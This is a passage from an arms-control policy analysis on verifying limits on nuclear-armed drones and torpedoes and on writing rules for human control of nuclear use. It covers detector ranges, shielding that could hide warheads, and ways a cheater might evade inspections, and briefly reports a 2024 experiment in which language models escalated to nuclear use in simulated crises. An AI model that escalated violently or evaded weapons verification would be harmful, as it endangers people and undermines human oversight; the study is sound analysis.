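The procedures above fail most clearly when a weapon never needs to be outside near a known site. The Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 had crossed Russia hidden in lorries, and the Russian authorities did not find them in time, even on their own territory. Those drones were much too small to carry a nuclear weapon, but a larger one with folding wings could fit in a shipping container, and satellite images would not show what was inside.

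Mobility causes a different problem because the inspecting side can see every vehicle at some point and still miscount them. Simultaneous displays prevent Russia from showing the same Burevestnik launcher twice, but they do not reveal a launcher that was already away from the base when the request arrived and stayed away. More frequent requests would make such absences harder to explain, particularly if the database listed nine launchers and the same one was repeatedly absent. But inspectors would not notice the absence of a tenth launcher that Russia had never declared.

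The best way to detect hidden production is to monitor what leaves the factory. Under START, American inspectors did this continuously at Votkinsk, Russia's main plant for solid-fuelled missiles. New START replaced this monitoring with the 48-hour notices. Russia would probably resist its return, but it suits Poseidon and Burevestnik, whose bulky reactors and specialised assembly presumably limit production to a few plants. Inspectors would only need to examine containers large enough to hold the weapon. Small drones are made in too many factories to monitor, and a country could also assemble them from ordinary parts in an undeclared workshop.

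## Checking which uncrewed vehicles carry nuclear weapons

Even a perfect count of a country's drones would not show how many carried nuclear weapons. A dual-capable weapon can carry either a nuclear or a conventional payload, and it may look the same from outside with either one. Inspectors might have to identify ten nuclear-armed drones among 2,000 conventional ones.

New START mostly avoided having to check which missiles carried nuclear weapons, because it counted even a conventional reentry vehicle as a warhead. This rule had little drawback, since almost all reentry vehicles were nuclear anyway. Applying it to drones would use up the whole 1,550-warhead limit on aircraft that carry cameras and conventional bombs. The rule would still suit Poseidon and Burevestnik, which have no known conventional versions. An agreement could count all of them as nuclear without requiring inspections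 of what they carry.

For other vehicles, checking the equipment generally gives an inspector longer-lasting information than checking the load. A drone needs particular wiring, fittings and locks to carry a nuclear weapon, and adding them usually takes a workshop. Once they are in place, a ground crew may need only an hour or two to load the weapon. An inspector who finds a conventional bomb aboard therefore can't conclude that the drone is unable to carry a nuclear one.

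The closest precedent is the sea-launched cruise missile, which the United States and the Soviet Union argued about throughout the START negotiations. *Verification of limits on long-range nuclear SLCMs* (Thomas, 1989) lists three difficulties that also apply to drones: counting the deployed missiles, telling nuclear from non-nuclear ones, and detecting secret production or stockpiles. *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), adds that a conventional missile could be designed for easy conversion, either by accepting a different warhead or by having space in its conventional warhead for an "insertable" nuclear component. A radiation detector would find nothing in the second kind until someone inserted the component. OTA thought a ban on convertible missiles was probably necessary but far from sufficient.

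### How New START tested objects declared non-nuclear

New START included one test of whether an object was nuclear. It applied to the uncounted decoys and ballast on missiles, and to objects on bombers that their owner declared non-nuclear. If inspectors picked such an object, the host had to satisfy them that it was non-nuclear. The host could choose to use a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons and ordinary materials give off hardly any.

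The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes how inspectors checked whether an object was non-nuclear. They normally brought the detector, which the host could examine and partly dismantle beforehand. At the base, the team first measured the natural background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber and used the result to calculate a threshold. They then placed the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the object and took two readings. If the average was no higher than the threshold, they recorded the object as non-nuclear. The host could shield nearby warheads so that their neutrons did not affect the reading, provided the shields did not cover the object itself.

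Radiation detection works very well for plutonium. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated the radiation from four simplified warhead designs. With 4 kilograms of plutonium, the neutron signal equalled the background at 25 metres. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so at 2 metres the signal would be about 150 times the background, which an inspector could easily detect.

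Uranium is much harder to detect than plutonium. One of the four designs had a uranium core inside a layer of tungsten and emitted about 30 neutrons a second, against 400,000 for the plutonium designs. Its signal was below the background even at the surface of the weapon, so it would probably have passed the New START test. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues chose that design as a worst case and doubted that either country had anything like it, but accepted that someone could build one. Inspectors could find it by firing neutrons at it and detecting the resulting fissions, but the host would have to allow a strong radiation source next to its weapons.

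Inspectors used New START's test only to confirm that an object was not nuclear, so there was no warhead design for the reading to reveal. The treaty did not require anyone to prove that a declared warhead was real.

### The Black Sea experiment

The best public evidence on detecting a real warhead comes from an experiment on 5 July 1989, when Soviet and American scientists took instruments to the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organised the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The *Slava* had launch tubes for 16 anti-ship cruise missiles, but the Soviet navy had removed all but one missile, which had a nuclear warhead and sat in a forward tube above the deck.

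The American team used a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays precisely enough to identify the isotope that emitted them. They had brought two, but one broke on the journey to Yalta. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) report in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that they put the other on the launch tube, about 73 centimetres from the missile's centre line, and recorded for 24 minutes in total. Their hosts had allowed only ten minutes. Cochran (2011) writes in *The Black Sea Experiment* that a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit, and that the scientists gained the extra time by adding "setup and calibration" periods.

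The detector counted 393 gamma rays a second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the open deck. The gamma-ray energies showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which together are very strong evidence of a nuclear weapon. The team calculated that a ten-minute measurement would have identified either material from about 4 metres above the warhead, but uranium-235 from only 1.5 metres at the side of the tube. A simpler detector that only counted gamma rays would have worked only within 2 to 5 metres, because background radiation varied by about a factor of two across the ship.

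Soviet scientists flew two helicopters carrying large neutron detectors past the ship *Slava*. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones along its length, and on both flights the neutron reading for the zone with the loaded launcher exceeded their threshold. The helicopters spent only about ten seconds passing it.

| Instrument | Distance from the warhead or ship | Result |
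|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector | 0.7 m from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors on two helicopters | About 30 m and 76–80 m from the ship | Located the loaded launcher |
| Soviet gamma detector in a truck, on a vessel alongside | Close to the ship | Detected radioactivity in the ship's steel, but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma "telescope" in a truck on shore | Well out of range of the anchored ship | Failed; its operators reported success at 12 m in port days earlier |

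The remaining three instruments were portable gamma detectors that added little to the American result.

The longer-range helicopter result is weaker than it looks. At 30 metres, the loaded zone gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres, it gave 2.9, against a threshold of 2.7. If the signal had weakened with the square of distance, the second reading would have been a little over 1, so chance probably contributed to the detection. Belyaev and colleagues designed the system to find a single warhead at 100 to 150 metres, but this flight is not good evidence that it could do so reliably.

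The test was also easy in other ways. The Americans knew which tube held the warhead, and their hosts suggested where to put the detector for the strongest signal. There was no shielding, and no one tried to hide anything. The experiment usefully showed that inspectors can confirm a warhead at close range when the host cooperates, but it did not test whether they could find one by searching.

### Distance, shielding and onboard reactors

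Measuring for longer increases the detection distance only slowly. The signal grows in proportion to time, while random variation in the background grows with the square root of time. Combining this with the effect of distance, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues found that the greatest detection distance is proportional to √S × (t ÷ b)^¼, where S is the number of neutrons the warhead emits each second, t is the measuring time and b is the background. Doubling the distance therefore takes 16 times as long. Depending on the detector, their plutonium designs were detectable at 15 to 40 metres in a minute and at 40 to 110 metres in an hour. These distances are upper limits because they assume a steady and well-known background.

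Shielding can defeat a detector, but it is heavy. To hide a plutonium warhead from a hand-held neutron detector a metre away for one minute, a cheat would need a blanket of lithium hydride 20 centimetres thick that weighed at least 300 kilograms. If a warhead contained a layer of depleted uranium, hiding its gamma rays could take 600 kilograms of tungsten or more. A small drone could not fly with that much extra weight. The cheat would do better to shield a storage box, or to move the warhead to another building until the inspectors had gone. Inspectors could detect shielding by passing gamma rays from their own source through the box, but only if the host let them near it.

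Poseidon and Burevestnik raise a different problem because each contains a reactor as well as a warhead. The neutron background near a reactor can be up to 100 times its normal level. Under the formula above, that increase would divide the detection distance by about 3.2, so a one-minute range of 15 to 40 metres would fall to about 5 to 13 metres. Detection would be harder still if the reactor's output varied. New START's procedure might also fail at the first step, because the team had to find a place where the background was below a fixed level before any testing.

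Those figures are for a working reactor with enough shielding for people to be nearby, but the reactor in a stored weapon would be switched off. If it had never run, its uranium fuel would emit few neutrons, and a detector could still pick out a plutonium warhead. But detecting uranium-235 would no longer be evidence of a warhead, because it could come from the fuel. If the reactor had run, radioactive waste in the fuel would emit gamma rays that could mask the warhead's.

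The Black Sea scientists agreed that a warhead stored near a reactor would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to detect with such instruments, but Belyaev and colleagues wrote that their system could find nuclear weapons even on nuclear-powered ships. Geometry largely explains the difference, because their method could separate two sources if they were at least about as far apart as the helicopter was from the ship. Poseidon is 24 metres long, so its warhead and reactor can be at most about 20 metres apart, and the detector would have to be within that distance of the torpedo. The torpedo would also have to be out of its submarine, since water absorbs neutrons well.

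A better method would be to detach the front section and measure it at least 50 metres from the rest of the weapon, as New START allowed for objects on missiles and bombers. Russia might refuse to take a nuclear torpedo apart in front of Americans, but the United States would have little reason to ask. The measurement would matter only if Russia claimed that some of its Poseidons were unarmed, for example for research. An agreement could count every Poseidon as nuclear-armed, apart from a few declared test vehicles.

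### Proving that a warhead is real without revealing its design

A detector good enough to identify a warhead may also record clues about how the warhead works. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues tested this by fitting simple models to their *Slava* data. Many designs fitted equally well, with 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium and a plutonium radius of 5.4 to 8 centimetres. They concluded that measuring for less than an hour from a few positions would not reveal sensitive details.

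Russian weapons laboratories later disputed that conclusion, with some justification. Cochran writes that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, compared the spectrum with a library of US designs. He was told that they had identified the warhead as a two-stage "oralloy burner" (oralloy is an American term for highly enriched uranium). Cochran did not think this harmed Soviet security. But it means that an experienced weapons designer can learn more from a spectrum than a university physicist can, so a host cannot judge the risk from public analyses.

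An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. The device takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. The host must be sure the device does not store or transmit anything else, and the inspector must be sure the host has not rigged it to show green. Each side therefore wants to take the device apart, and neither wants the other to handle it last. Under New START, the parties handled a simpler version of the problem by storing neutron detectors in tamper-proof containers and testing them before use.

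Collecting less data also helps. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues suggested detectors that record only a few narrow energy bands, enough to recognise uranium and plutonium. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues suggested using a jointly written program to search X-ray images of missiles and report only concentrations of dense material.

Since 2014, physicists at Princeton University have worked on a way to check warheads without recording their secret design. Inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and through the one they want to check, then compare how many reach a set of detectors behind each. The host secretly loads the detectors with counts beforehand. Suppose 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead to one detector, and the host has loaded that detector with 700. An inspector checking a genuine warhead sees only the total, 1,000, and does not learn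 the 300. If a fake lets 500 through, the total is 1,200, which exposes the fake. The inspector chooses at random which loaded detectors go behind which warhead, so the host cannot adjust them to suit a fake. In 2016 the Princeton group demonstrated the method using arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. The method still requires a first warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors pick from a deployed missile.

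A cap on nuclear drones may not require information barriers. Inspectors would mainly need to test weapons declared conventional, because a country gains nothing under a cap by declaring a conventional weapon as nuclear. New START's neutron count is enough for most of these tests. Information barriers matter more if a country promises to dismantle warheads, because it could then hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

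### Payloads, design differences or separate bases

Inspecting payloads is the most direct approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed* describes a 1989 plan for each country to bring its sea-launched cruise missiles to special facilities on land. Inspectors would scan each missile with high-energy rays to see whether it was nuclear or conventional, then mark it with a "fingerprint". After that, they would mostly need to check the marks. This plan suits missiles that stay in sealed canisters until launch, but it suits drones poorly because ground crews open the weapons bay before every mission and would break any seal on it.

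If nuclear and non-nuclear versions of a vehicle must look different, inspectors can check the vehicle instead of the weapon. New START took this approach with bombers, requiring nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type to be "distinguishable". When the United States converted its B-1B bombers to conventional use, it had to exhibit one within a year of the treaty taking effect and show what had changed. Once the United States had converted them all, Russia could visit one of their two bases each year and examine up to three aircraft for the same features.

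Even so, the two countries disagreed about which changes were good enough. Russia never accepted the way the United States converted some of its B-52H bombers, and Vaddi and Acton report that it considered the procedure ineffective. The B-52H is a large aircraft that Russia had studied for decades. Converting a small drone mostly by removing a connector and some software would be much harder to defend.

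The drafters would do better to require conventional drones to lack something that a nuclear mission needs, such as a weapons bay long enough for the bomb, than to require a painted stripe or an added fin on nuclear drones. A stripe or fin is useful when the owner is honest, but a cheat would leave it off. Omitting a necessary feature is hard to fake and slow to reverse, but it also restricts which conventional weapons the drone can carry.

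The third approach is to keep nuclear and non-nuclear versions apart. New START banned basing nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers together, but made an exception for bombers of the same type because the United States wanted to keep both kinds of B-52H at one base. At bases using the exception, inspectors could check up to two of the non-nuclear bombers on each visit. Vaddi and Acton proposed a similar rule barring ships and submarines with nuclear-armed long-range glide missiles from also carrying long-range conventional cruise or glide missiles.

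| Rule | What inspectors check | Main cost to the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect payloads | Whether a weapon aboard is nuclear | Access to armed vehicles | Crews can change the payload afterwards |
| Require visible differences | Whether conventional vehicles lack nuclear equipment | Two versions of each vehicle | Some changes are easy to reverse |
| Separate bases or carriers | Whether anything nuclear is at a conventional site | Extra bases; less freedom to move forces | Vehicles can move to the nuclear site in a crisis |

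Separation is the most practical of the three for drones. Inspectors at a conventional base would not have to tell nuclear and conventional versions apart, since a single nuclear weapon, or a single drone equipped for one, would be a violation. Separation also helps in a crisis, when an inspection from the month before cannot show what drones are carrying now. If they take off from a base that has never held nuclear weapons, the other side has some reason to think they are conventional. However, the owner's few nuclear bases become obvious targets.

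### The 1991 declarations on cruise missiles

The United States refused to include sea-launched cruise missiles in START, partly because it considered limits on them "inherently unverifiable". The two governments settled for parallel declarations outside the treaty, which the *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes as politically but not legally binding. Each side would announce every year the maximum number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. Neither side would deploy more than 880 of these missiles.

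The declarations provided for no inspections. The limit applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so either country could have kept any number ashore. It was also higher than any existing or planned American inventory, so the United States gave up nothing by accepting it. The declarations did require each side to tell the other which classes of ship could carry the missiles, and both sides renounced cruise missiles with more than one nuclear weapon.

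The declarations soon became almost irrelevant. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush pledged to remove nuclear cruise missiles from American ships and submarines, and President Mikhail Gorbachev pledged the same for Soviet ones, so the expected number in each annual declaration fell to zero. The American military had resisted this step. In December 1989, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Cochran that one objection to storing such weapons ashore was the lack of effective verification. Verification had not improved by the time Bush acted, but the Soviet Union was collapsing.

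OTA found that, in checking a limit, the United States could not have detected secret stockpiles or a small number of illegal deployments, even with inspections. It would also have had great difficulty spotting preparations to load nuclear missiles. Inspections could have shown what ships carried from day to day and forced a cheat to work at hidden sites. OTA did not find this weakness alarming, because each side would still have had at least 3,000 strategic weapons, and even a few hundred hidden cruise missiles would not have changed much. It warned that hidden missiles would matter if the two countries made very deep cuts.

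The same reasoning supports accepting weak checks on nuclear drones for now. Twenty hidden drones would add about 1 per cent to Russia's deployed strategic warheads. However, a short-range nuclear drone could matter a good deal to a neighbouring country, whatever its effect on the US-Russian balance, and a declaration would do little to reassure that country.

The declarations of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles lasted only until START expired in 2009. The United States decided in 2010 to retire its missiles, but in 2020 Vaddi and Acton listed Russia's as the only strategic-range nuclear weapons in either arsenal that New START did not limit. Cochran thinks both countries would have been better off verifying the cuts at the time, because an early record of what each side had would have made later declarations easier to believe. That argument is stronger for drones, because no country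 is known to have a nuclear-armed one and a record begun now could therefore start at zero.

### A base with both kinds of drone

Suppose an air base has 60 large drones of the same type. Their owner declares that 10 are nuclear and 50 are conventional, and that each can carry one weapon. The nuclear weapons are in a bunker on the base.

Inspectors who checked only payloads might find all 60 drones unarmed, as bombers normally are. They would then have nothing to measure, and they could not enter the bunker. If the 50 conventional drones were armed, testing them all with one detector would take 25 hours, at half an hour each including setup. Finding no nuclear weapons would show only that all 50 were conventional when measured. Crews could load nuclear weapons on them the following night, since all the drones are the same type and the bunker is nearby.

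A rule on design differences would help if the 50 conventional drones lacked the fittings for a nuclear weapon. The owner would exhibit one drone of each version, and inspectors could then look for the recorded differences whether the drones were armed or empty. But if the difference was a cable and a release lock, the base's workshop might refit several drones a day. Inspectors would want to know whether the workshop had the spare parts, which could lead to another long argument about what they were allowed to see.

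Under separate basing, the ten nuclear drones would move to another base, along with the contents of the bunker. The first base could then have no nuclear weapons, no nuclear-equipped drones and no bunker guarded like a nuclear store. Inspectors could use the neutron test on any suspicious item, and the owner would have little reason to refuse, since testing a conventional bomb would reveal no nuclear secrets. In a crisis, the 50 drones could still fly to the nuclear base. If it was 1,000 kilometres away and they flew at 500 kilometres an hour, they would arrive in two hours. The owner should therefore have to announce any visit, and the drones should still lack nuclear fittings so that crews could not load nuclear weapons onto them on arrival.

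Under a complete ban of the kind Gottemoeller suggested, every drone base would follow the rules for conventional drone bases. That would be simpler to inspect, and it would remove any legitimate reason to train drone crews to handle nuclear weapons. Inspection would be hardest at ordinary air bases where drones shared a runway with nuclear bombers, because nuclear weapons would be lawfully stored a short drive away and inspectors would again have to look for cables. The ban should keep drones large enough to carry a nuclear weapon away from bomber bases, or require any that stay there to be physically unable to carry the bombers' weapons.

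## Writing and checking a rule on human control

Limits on vehicles and warheads would leave open who, or what, decides to use them. Governments usually answer with a promise of "human control", but the phrase can stand for at least three different rules:

- A decision rule: a person must decide to use a nuclear weapon.
- A recall rule: a person must be able to recall or disable the weapon after launch.
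- A targeting rule: no AI may select or change the weapon's target.

A weapon can satisfy one of these rules and break another. An ICBM that officers launch on a president's order at a target people chose satisfies the decision and targeting rules, but nobody can call it back. A drone that picked its own target would break the targeting rule even if a person had ordered the attack and could still cancel it.

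### How the rules would affect existing weapons

The table applies the rules to weapons that exist or are in testing, going by public evidence.

| Weapon | Decision rule | Recall rule | Targeting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs and SLBMs | Complies | Fails | Complies if people approve the targets |
| Cruise missile on a crewed bomber | Complies | Fails once the missile leaves the bomber | Complies if people approve the targets |
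| Bomb on a crewed bomber | Complies | Complies until the crew drops the bomb | Complies if people approve the targets |
| Poseidon | Complies | Unknown | No evidence of a breach |
| Burevestnik | Complies | Unknown | No evidence of a breach |

Read literally, the recall rule would outlaw nearly every nuclear missile that the United States and Russia have. A ballistic missile cannot turn round, so "disabling" it would mean destroying it or its warheads in flight. Test missiles carry a destruct system in case they stray off course. Armed forces leave it out of operational missiles, largely because an enemy that learned the command could stop a whole attack. An ICBM also reaches its target in about half an hour, so leaders would have little time to reconsider a launch.

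A recall rule makes more sense for slow weapons. A drafter might write:

> "If an uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon can travel for more than eight hours, a person must be able to turn it back or disable its weapon until it releases the weapon or reaches its target."

A subsonic cruise missile needs about three hours to fly 2,500 kilometres, so the eight-hour threshold would exempt most cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones. It would cover Burevestnik, if the reported 15-hour flight took place, and Poseidon, which Horowitz and colleagues calculate would need more than ten hours to reach its target even if Russia launched it near Bermuda. Because radio hardly works deep underwater, the rule would nearly ban Poseidon, and Russia would presumably treat it as a ban.

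The main difficulty with the decision rule is defining what counts as a decision. The rule looks easy otherwise, because no government has said that it lets software launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack destroyed its leadership. Accounts differ on how automated it was. Horowitz and colleagues write that a person still made the final decision to launch, but that the system bypassed the normal chain of command and gave that authority to whichever officer was on duty. On that account, Perimeter would satisfy a rule that merely required "a person" to decide, but would break one that required the president to decide.

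Standing orders are another gap. Suppose a leader switches on a program that will launch missiles if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the capital. The leader has made a decision, but about a hypothetical attack, and software judges whether the attack has happened. A tighter rule could read:

> "Nobody may launch a nuclear weapon, or release one from an uncrewed vehicle, unless a person with legal authority has ordered that particular use. An order that takes effect when software detects an event does not count."

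This would still allow automation that only transmits an order a person has already given. From 1968 the United States had a system that, once a person had activated it, could transmit launch messages even if US command centres were destroyed.

No wording of the decision rule can guarantee that the person thinks independently. An officer with a few minutes to act who approves whatever the computer recommends has still "decided", so the rule does little to ensure that the advice is good. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. His screen had displayed "launch" and "missile strike", though the sensors had only detected flashes. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reading "flash" would have left more of the interpretation to him.

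What the targeting rule covers depends on what "AI" and "select" mean. The United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other after the Cold War. But Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would reportedly switch back to their wartime targets automatically, and either country could retarget its missiles in about ten seconds. Stored instructions can make that automatic switch without machine learning, so a ban on AI target selection would not affect it, even though the software would determine where an accidentally launched missile landed.

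Weapons that home on ships are a harder case. When the seeker finds several ships, software makes the last choice between them. Putin listed carrier groups among Poseidon's targets, and after a long journey the torpedo would need to find a moving group for itself, receive fresh orders, or rely on a very large explosion. A rule that tolerates some homing could require human approval of the target and specify how large an area or group counts as one target:

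> "Software may not assign a nuclear weapon to a target, or move it to a different one, unless a person has approved that target for that weapon."

The wording covers all software, which avoids an argument about what counts as AI. It would let AI suggest targets for people to approve. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, would go further and keep AI-assisted software out of choosing targets, both in war plans and when commanders revise them during a conflict. His version better addresses the risk that people approve targets in a hurry, but it would be more disruptive. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's work of interpreting data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in using AI for planning and predictive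 maintenance while leaving critical decisions to human judgement. A rule is more likely to be accepted if it names the forbidden function and does not restrict maintenance.

### What governments have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and intelligence analysis, where AI is most useful to armed forces. That June, Britain had already promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times". Taken literally, that promise would cover the time after launch, when Britain has no control over its missiles.

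In May 2024, a US State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make similar declarations, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China did so that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the 2022 promise, since it covers the decision but not the information behind it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls it "low-hanging fruit" because national leaders were very unlikely to let a machine make that decision anyway. Gottemoeller was more hopeful about it as a starting point, but wrote a year later that its precise meaning had "yet to be determined".

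American policy has kept the principle of human control under both recent presidents, though the wording varies. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the texts. Congress legislated for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, but not in preparing the advice the president receives. The Trump administration's report to the May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers both, promising a human "in the loop" for informing and executing those decisions. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" refers to weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets, so it is hard to apply to an early-warning computer, which doesn't attack anything.

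None of these promises requires a government to be able to recall a weapon. They also largely leave open whether AI may be used to choose targets, although the word "informing" might cover it.

In 2025, Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear-armed parties to the NPT to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on 1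 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all voted against the resolution in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The three Western states had made much the same promise in 2022, so their votes are poor evidence that they wanted to automate launch decisions. The resolution goes beyond a statement of principle because it covers whole communications systems as well as the launch decision, and asks governments to report on how they put their policies into practice.

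Some countries that did not oppose the resolution also had reservations. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about next steps. That criticism seems fair, because a state could satisfy the resolution with a policy document that repeated its wording.

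The US-Chinese talks of November 2026 produced less in writing than those in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Bessent's version covers all military decisions, but it requires only that humans be involved, which is weaker than requiring human control. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is still more useful to a drafter. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised in the Shenzhen declaration would be one place to develop it.

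A binding rule on human control seems some way off. UN talks on autonomous weapons in general ended with an agreement to hold more talks, after opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Russia's objection and the Bulletin proposal

*Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* (Rodgers and Horschig, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the day after New START expired, proposes an international ban on launches controlled by AI alone. It reports that Russia has resisted an agreement on AI in nuclear command on the grounds that nobody could verify it. Rodgers and Horschig call the ban an easy win and reply that several nuclear states already keep a human in the loop, so it would "codify and reinforce existing practice" without imposing a radical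 new constraint.

Russia gave other reasons for its vote at the UN. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records the Russian delegate arguing that the resolution was premature because countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently. He also wanted the subject discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of strategic stability. Russia had made a similar complaint in December 2024, when it called human control an important constraint on military AI but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements.

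The complaint about definitions has some merit. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, also finds limited clarity about such terms and national positions. But a lack of definitions is a reason to negotiate some, and Russia could propose its own.

Russia has since moved closer to the others on the principle of human control. Its report to the 2026 NPT conference said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under the strict control of its top leadership. *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary on the report, calls this encouraging and apparently new for Russia. All five NPT-recognised nuclear powers have now endorsed human control in some form, which strengthens the claim that a ban would record existing practice.

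That claim means that honest governments would lose little by signing, but it does not answer the objection about verification, because it does not help anyone detect a dishonest one. All five states follow the practice in peacetime, but one of them could change course if it came to fear losing its second-strike capability, and the others might not notice. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter when developing it.

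Secretly breaking a rule on human control would give a country less advantage than secretly adding missiles. If Russia automated its launch decisions, the United States would face a greater risk of accidental war, but it would have little reason to automate its own, since it could still protect its submarines and keep its leaders able to communicate. However, if American planners believed that Russian software could order an attack within seconds, they might want faster software too. An unverified ban is therefore worth having, but it would not give either side much reason to relax precautions against a fast attack.

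### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors normally measure physical things. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, since their warheads differed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no equivalent test yet. Independent experts can check a neutron reading against an objective standard. Researchers have methods for partly tracing how a neural network reaches its outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods give evidence that all experts would accept.

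Inspectors often can't tell from hardware whether a person or software is in control. An uncrewed bomber needs a radio, a flight computer and an electrical connection to its weapon release in either case. The difference may be one line of code that makes the computer wait for permission, which an inspector couldn't detect even by photographing every component.

Inspectors might find the line of code that governs human control if they could read the program, but no government would give an adversary the source code of a nuclear bomber. The code would also show how the aircraft avoids radar, which routes it can fly and where a hacker might get in. Even if a government did share the code, inspectors would have to confirm that the aircraft was running the program they had read. Machine-learned software would be harder still to check, because much of its behaviour depends on millions or billions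 of learned numbers that a person cannot read as rules.

After an inspection, a technician with a maintenance laptop could load different software in minutes and leave no visible trace. Both countries also have legitimate reasons to update software often, so an update is not suspicious in itself.

Testing avoids the secrecy problem but covers only the conditions the testers try. If a program ordered an unauthorised release once in every 10,000 simulated crises, a thousand independent tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers had five language models make decisions for imaginary countries. Violent or nuclear escalation was rare but occurred in most of the models, and some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Those models are now old and none controlled a weapon, but the experiment illustrates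 why a short series of good results is weak evidence that a system is safe.

Deliberate cheating is even harder to catch. A hidden wartime mode might respond only to a secret 64-bit code, which has about 18 billion billion possible values, so inspectors could test the aircraft for years without finding it. The automation might also be outside the aircraft. Perimeter's important parts were in the command system, and a computer in a bunker could send an uncrewed bomber the same signal an officer would.

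One approach would restrict the riskiest software before asking anyone to inspect it. The European Leadership Network, a research group in London, recommends that the nuclear powers score AI models for risk and suspend the use of high-risk ones in nuclear systems, according to Russia Matters' *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*. The scoring might help a government police its own contractors, but it would not remove the verification problem, because each government would be scoring models that the others could not see.

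### Substitutes for inspecting software

Since inspectors are unlikely to see the code, an agreement would have to rely on indirect evidence. The easiest requirement to check is that any aircraft carrying nuclear weapons have people aboard. Inspectors could confirm that each nuclear bomber had seats, controls and life support. They could not confirm that the crew controlled the weapon, because the release mechanism might also respond to software or to a signal from the ground. They also could not tell from a cockpit whether anyone was in it during a nuclear mission. The requirement cannot apply to missiles or torpedoes.

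Physical authorisation devices act on the weapon itself. The United States has used coded locks called permissive action links since the 1960s. The lock prevents the warhead from working until it receives the right code. Inspectors might watch a demonstration on a dummy weapon, first without a code and then with one. This would show that the lock on the dummy worked, but not that every real weapon had one or that a person supplied the code. On an uncrewed aircraft, the code would arrive by radio or from an onboard computer, and the right code would release the lock whether an officer or a program sent it.

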